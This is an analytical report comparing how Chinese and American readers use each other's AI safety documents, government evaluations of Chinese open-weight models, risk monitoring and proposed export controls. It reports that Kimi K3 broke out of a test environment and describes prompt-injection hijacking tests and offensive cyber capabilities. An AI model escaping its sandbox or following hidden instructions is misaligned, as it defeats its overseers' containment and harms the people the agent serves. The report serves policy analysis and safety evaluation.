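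Even without compelling a company, the US military might buy a version of its model with fewer restrictions than the public one, and the public might never see a safety report on it. The Risk Reports that Anthropic promised in February cover its public models and some internal ones, and a model supplied only to the military doesn't clearly belong to either group. The government could also restrain a company that had made no promises. In either case, Chinese readers couldn't reliably infer the government's intentions from the company's policy.

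For Chinese analysts who want to know Washington's intentions, official orders and plans are a better source than a company's safety policy. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report by a team at Fudan University, relies mainly on government documents, including the executive order in which President Trump reversed his predecessor's AI policy and the July 2025 AI plan in which the White House declares that America and its allies "must win this race". Yao concludes that the United States no longer wants just to stay ahead of China but to open up an "absolute capability gap". That may exaggerate how consistent American policy is, and Yao also describes the policy on chip exports as volatile.

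The company documents contain some indirect evidence about attitudes in Washington. When Anthropic explained why it had rewritten its policy, it complained that the political climate now favoured competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had not yet won much support at the federal level. Anthropic works closely with American officials and had little to gain by annoying them, which is a reason to believe the complaint. But it was also justifying a weakened promise, so it had a reason to blame somebody else.

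### How Chinese institutions have used the documents

CAICT has shown the clearest official interest in the American documents. When it asked Chinese companies about their safety practices in 2025, it pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. CAICT evidently thought these were good enough to learn from, though using a framework as a model doesn't require believing that its developer will keep every promise in it.

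Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist who translates Chinese writing about AI in his newsletter ChinAI, found other foreign influences in a 2025 CAICT report on AI safety. The report cites a German research centre's paper on jailbreaks, Stanford's annual AI Index and an international software security project's list of security flaws in language models. The sources Ding picks out are all academic or technical, and none is a company policy. The report's four authors were affiliated with CAICT, the AIIA, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, so the readers of this foreign research include people close to the police as well as to industry.

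According to Concordia AI, CAICT has also observed that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. A CAICT reader of an American system card would probably recognise the testing methods but find many of the questions unfamiliar.

Yao's team at Fudan mostly uses American companies' disclosures as evidence of danger. Its report cites Anthropic's announcement in May 2026 that a preview of Claude Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in its first month of restricted testing. The report treats this figure as a plain sign of the model's power, though the announcement was also good publicity for Anthropic. Yao warns that widespread misuse of such a model could disrupt critical infrastructure. The report also places today's AI systems at level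 three of OpenAI's five-level scale of progress towards general intelligence. Chinese readers who distrust American companies' safety promises may still believe the companies' claims about how powerful their models are.

A newspaper for Communist Party officials has covered the companies' troubles. On 30 September 2026, *Study Times* published an article by Zeng Yi, the Beijing institute director who helped to grade companies for the AI Safety Index. The newspaper belongs to the Central Party School, which trains officials, and aims to keep them informed about new trends. Colville reports that Zeng pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's difficulties in controlling their agents, and warned that AI could cause a disaster comparable to Chernobyl. Zeng argued that nobody should deploy artificial superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than humans, until scientists had confirmed that people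 could control it. He also called for countries to agree on safety red lines.

Among named Chinese experts, Zeng most clearly gives weight to American companies' accounts of their own failures. He seems to believe them and uses them to argue that officials should act before a crisis. China's national AI safety framework, published two weeks before his article, also describes a case much like the attack on Hugging Face. American incident reports therefore seem to have had more influence in China than the policies meant to prevent the incidents.

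American documents are only part of the reason for China's growing interest in loss of control. Xi Jinping mentioned the risk in a speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, the first time he is known to have done so in connection with AI specifically. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests that Chinese leaders treated the safety of the most advanced models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and began to take it more seriously as Chinese models got closer to the frontier. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, cautions in the same collection that the party may mean something slightly different by "control" than foreign safety researchers do.

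There is no public evidence that a Chinese ministry has used Anthropic's or OpenAI's pause conditions to decide its policy, or that a Chinese company has tried to meet them. There is also no public sign of an official translation of either policy, although Chinese specialists can read the English. Officials may have discussed the conditions in private. If they haven't, the invitation Anthropic says it is making hasn't reached the people who could accept it.

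Some Chinese scholars would probably want more than a company's promise. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has argued that the State Council, China's cabinet, should have legal authority to suspend development or deployment of a dangerous AI system, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. He based his argument on scientists' warnings about superintelligence, not on any American company's policy. With that authority, the government could order an unwilling Chinese company to pause. American companies would want to know what would lead Beijing to use that power.

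## What can American readers learn from Chinese documents and models?

American readers often have to judge whether a Chinese developer that publishes nothing about dangerous capabilities tests for them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all firms run such tests and the other half publish nothing. If 90% of the firms that test publish their results, a firm's silence lowers the chance that it tests from 50% to about 9%. If only 10% publish, the chance falls only to about 47%. American publishing habits are therefore a poor guide to whether a silent Chinese firm runs tests.

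Where few firms publish, two readers with opposite views of Chinese companies can also find nothing on the same website and keep roughly the opinions they had. Suppose the more suspicious reader starts with a 20% estimate that a firm tests its models, instead of 50%. If one in ten testing firms publishes, silence lowers that estimate only to about 18%.

Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows for what share of the models they safety-tested they published results. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 models, or 3.6% of Chinese releases, but it couldn't count the models that companies had tested privately. The share could be anywhere from 3.6%, if the companies tested every model, to 100%, if they tested only those 31.

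### What the weights add

Open weights give outsiders another source of evidence. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it reported no results for cyberattack skills, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the testing centre in the US Commerce Department. CAISI downloaded the weights and measured all three on its own servers, without needing Z.ai's consent.

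CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark results for GLM-5.2 to make sure it had set the model up correctly. It then compared GLM-5.2 with American models. The table gives some of the scores, all out of 100.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning known flaws in browser software into attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
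| Difficult capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting a program in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

CAISI's programming test is more revealing than the mathematics scores, on which GLM-5.2 appears to have caught up. CAISI wrote the test and keeps it private, so no developer could have trained on the answers. Z.ai had claimed that its model's coding ability lay roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on this test than the older Opus 4.6.

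GLM-5.2 did better in the hijacking tests. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document, hoping that an AI agent will read and follow them. CAISI used the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks in each scenario, and none took control of GLM-5.2. Against automated attacks tailored to each model, it held out longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. Z.ai could have reported good results here but hadn't published any, so a company's failure to publish results doesn't necessarily mean that they are bad.

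In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it never refused practical tasks in developing an attack when CAISI didn't state a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the biology result doesn't show whether they would have been useful.

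CAISI tested the American models with the filters that ordinary users encounter, but tested GLM-5.2 with only the safeguards its developer had trained into the model. That is the right comparison for assessing the risk from criminals who download GLM-5.2 and run it themselves. It doesn't show how safe Z.ai's own online service is, because CAISI didn't test that service, which may also have filters and monitoring that aren't part of the weights.

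A tester also can't learn from the weights which tests the developer ran or what it found. NVIDIA, which offers Moonshot's Kimi K3 to its customers, publishes a model card that lists the size of the training data and the source of the testing data as "Undisclosed". Outsiders can't examine models that a company never releases at all. If Moonshot had abandoned a model last year because it was too helpful with pathogens, that would be excellent evidence of caution, but outsiders would have no way to discover it.

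### How far behind are the Chinese models?

CAISI has evaluated Chinese models since 2025. It announced that in its first evaluation, DeepSeek's models did worse than American ones on performance, security and cost. In November 2025 it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet. In 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

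DeepSeek no longer has a cost disadvantage against comparable American models. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the most competitively priced American model of similar ability, and found DeepSeek's model cheaper to use on five of seven benchmarks.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the gap in cyberattack skills more closely. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually require ten years' experience in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier.

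The second kind of test simulated an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The model had to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also seven months older and was not among the leading models for cyberattack even when it was new.

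AISI estimated that Chinese open-weight models trailed by four to seven months overall, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks to test on. A model that stalls partway through a network may lack a particular hacking skill, or may just be bad at keeping to a long plan. The simulated networks also had no defenders. AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it didn't try hard to get the best performance from them.

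CAISI independently found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, the same model AISI matched it with on the short tasks. The four-month figure for that kind of work is fairly trustworthy because two governments' testers used different tasks and got much the same result. The figure doesn't cover biology, which AISI didn't test in this study.

AISI's cost estimates may worry defenders as much as the gap does. One full run at the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker might use a weaker model if about 70 attempts with it cost the same as one with a stronger model.

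AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it performed far worse than the leading American models but better than GLM-5.2, and that its safeguards didn't block offensive cyber work. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it completed all 32 steps of the simulated attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 had typically stalled after about 11 steps. The evaluators had given Kimi K3 initial access to the network, which was deliberately vulnerable.

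Kimi K3 also broke out of one of AISI's test environments, according to the Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. It didn't try to attack other companies' websites. Colville knew of no Chinese agent that had escaped a properly secured sandbox, but both accounts could be right if AISI's environment had a security gap. Moonshot's own papers don't mention such attempts, so we know about them only from outside testers.

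### A monitor in Beijing

Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that co-wrote the Shanghai framework, tests American and Chinese models side by side on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. It gives each model a risk index in four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a post about an earlier version of the platform, reports that the highest index in each area rose over a year, by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models kept low indices throughout. Since these were among the most capable models available, the index must reflect safeguards as well as ability. The indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax spiked early and then declined.

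By May 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety on loss of control had stagnated, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of its risk-monitoring platform on 19 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and in August the newsletter reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold", much more steeply than in the earlier year. Some of that rise may reflect changes in the platform rather than in the models, because a new version can have harder tests or a different scale.

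The platform is particularly useful to American readers because Concordia AI, which runs it, works with Chinese developers, including Z.ai, and has an obvious interest in staying on good terms with them. It therefore has little apparent reason to exaggerate when it reports that American models carry less risk than Chinese ones.

### Two American readings of the same record

American analysts disagree sharply about what this means. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concludes that advanced Chinese AI is a serious and growing threat to the United States. Remler, who formerly led AI policy in a State Department office, says the Communist Party tolerates no independent centres of power. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to cooperate with intelligence work. He infers that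 the state can use any Chinese company for its own ends, whatever the company's managers want.

He then describes two ways the danger could reach America. The party could use the models directly, for instance in cyberattacks or espionage. Or, even if nobody in Beijing intended it, the models could spread because they are cheap and open, leaving foreign businesses dependent on software with built-in political bias and security weaknesses.

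Remler reads China's safety rules as part of the same system. He points out that the 2025 version of the national safety framework listed "challenges to existing social order" as a risk. He concludes that Chinese AI governance "is not about safety in the Western sense" and calls it an instrument of political control. Singer compared the two countries' safety pledges and thought their developers were converging.

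Remler and Singer are to some extent answering different questions. Remler mostly asks what the Chinese state could do with a company's models, while Singer asks whether the companies recognise the need for safeguards. A company could test thoroughly whether its model gives help with pathogens and still have to hand the model to the army. Evidence of good testing therefore wouldn't refute Remler, and the intelligence law doesn't refute Singer. American companies could face similar demands under the Defense Production Act.

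They conflict on whether Chinese rules address severe harm, and Remler's account is out of date on this point. He published it in June 2026, and in September China's internet regulator warned about loss of control and about AI's use in biology, according to AI Safety in China, and the new national framework described agents breaking out of test environments. Political control remains a large part of Chinese AI policy, but Remler's phrase "not about safety in the Western sense" is now too sweeping.

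Some of his evidence also applies more to one company than to China as a whole. He reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. A month later, CAISI's best public attacks failed to hijack GLM-5.2 at all. The two tests may not be comparable, but anyone choosing a Chinese model should look up results for that specific model.

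Remler is more persuasive about how to measure the danger. He wants Washington to focus on what Chinese models can do and worry less about how far they trail American ones. A Chinese model that can break into a hospital's network is dangerous even if an American model could do it faster. AISI's measure helps defenders plan their work. Open-weight models tend to catch up with closed ones after some months, so defenders who can use the best closed models know roughly how long they have to fix the weaknesses those models find.

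He also wants the Commerce Department to publish an assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. When he wrote, it had published three, each weeks or months late. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, 22 days after the model came out. CAISI published it even though officials had reportedly told it in June to pause publication, so the pause was either short or didn't apply to Chinese models.

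Events in November 2026 could support either side. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said models were approaching the point where their cyber skills, and soon their biological ones, could do real harm. An optimist could point out that American companies had also been restricting their most cyber-capable models. But the Chinese companies acted after their government had proposed to ban the export of some offensive AI tools, which could support the other side. Charles Li, an analyst at the cybersecurity organisation TeamT5, said Beijing increasingly regards these abilities as strategic assets.

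Concern about misuse would be the likelier motive if the companies removed the skills from every version, but Remler's reading would look better if they removed them only from the versions foreigners can get and kept full-strength versions for the Chinese state. Outsiders can't tell which the companies did, because they can test only the versions they can obtain.

### Would a Chinese SB 53 make Beijing more credible?

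The Chinese government regularly calls for international cooperation on AI safety. Would Americans have more reason to believe these appeals if China had a disclosure law as strong as California's SB 53?

A close copy of California's SB 53 would do almost nothing in China. No released Chinese model had reached the law's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations by 20 October 2026, according to ChinaTalk, which cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the threshold. Alibaba therefore probably wasn't breaking Californian law when it published no framework.

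If China set a lower threshold, so that the law covered DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, American readers would learn something even if a company published nothing, because it would be breaking the law. They could also check some of what the companies published. If a developer reported that its open-weight model was poor at cyberattack, CAISI could download the model and test the claim, which Californian readers can't do with GPT-6 Astra.

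Readers would still have to trust the reported results of tests that nobody can repeat. For example, a company might have to report whether an agent had escaped during training. In the United States, an employee, a journalist or a lawsuit could expose a false report. These checks are weaker in China, where an employee would take a bigger risk by contradicting a company the regulator had approved. American readers would want to see a Chinese regulator publicly punish a well-known company for a false safety report. One such case would probably do more for Beijing's credibility than the text of the law.

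Even a well-enforced law would support only some of the Chinese government's claims. It would be good evidence that the government wants companies to look for severe risks, since testing costs money and an unfavourable result could delay a release. It wouldn't show that the Chinese army restricts its own use of AI, or that the government would keep an agreement to slow down. Chinese officials could make the same objection to appeals from the US government, since SB 53 is a state law that doesn't bind federal agencies.

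The claim is therefore right about companies and mostly wrong about the state. It also leaves out alternatives to publication. Beijing could gain much of the same credibility without a new law by letting foreign experts inspect some of the safety assessments it already receives.

### What export controls would do to the evidence

China may soon restrict the evidence that American testers rely on most. In the export controls it proposed on 16 October 2026, 23 of the 40 technologies concern AI. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code or design of certain large models. A model qualifies if it meets any one of three conditions:

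- its training used at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities.

The second condition matters most for now. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models of that size, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, and expects the next releases from several other developers to reach it. The third condition is vague because the draft doesn't name a ranking. The measures also include safety performance, so a company might need a licence because its model was unusually safe.

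*China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says the commerce ministry wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The controls would exempt technology that is already public, so they wouldn't affect copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded. The ministry promises automatic licences for open-source projects, so companies could go ahead with exports once they had registered them. AI Safety in China concluded that the controls were "not the end of open weight".

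Companies also have their own reasons to keep publishing model weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that a start-up short of chips struggles to serve its users while training its next model. If it publishes the weights, other people can run the model on their own hardware, and the publicity helps it attract investors and staff.

It is less clear how the exemption would apply to a new model, because its weights aren't public until the company publishes them. According to ChinaTalk, companies have an incentive to rush the release of large models before the rules become final. That would be bad for safety testing, although it would give foreign testers more models to test in the short run. The public could comment on the measures until 15 November, and *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026),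 by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still described them as a proposal on 3 December.

If the ministry grants automatic licences freely, American testers will lose little, and Chinese officials will gain a record of what companies export. If it doesn't, or if companies decide that registration is too much trouble, testers will have to send their questions to the developer's own service, which the draft doesn't count as an export. Running a restricted model on servers abroad does count, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* notes that Z.ai already does this through Amazon.

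CAISI could still learn a lot by testing a Chinese company's service, including how well its filters work, which it can't learn from weights. But it would have to show the developer its private test questions, and the developer could change the model between tests. CAISI also couldn't see what the model would do with its safeguards removed. American researchers studying Chinese models would face the same limits as Chinese researchers studying Claude.

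The controls could also distort comparisons over time. The draft targets the largest and most capable models, so the weights that remain easy to get might be those of weaker models. AISI would then find open-weight models falling further behind, even if the best Chinese models were catching up. Reducing a model's cyber skills causes a similar problem. A low cyber score for Hy4 might mean that Tencent can't build a model that is good at cyberattacks, or that it chose not to release one.

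There are signs of this already. According to Ding and Anderson, Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model in November without the weights. They connect the decision with the government's signals, but Alibaba had kept some earlier models closed and may have wanted to charge for this one. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that China may go on to regulate open-weight models in tiers.

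American officials would have mixed feelings about losing access to the weights. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, and fewer open weights would give criminals less to work with. But officials would also know less about what Chinese companies and the Chinese state can do with the models they keep private. Testing models before release is a partial remedy. AISI and CAISI apparently did this with Kimi K3, since TechInformed reports that Moonshot published the weights later. If Moonshot offered a model only through its own service, such testing would depend on the company's cooperation.
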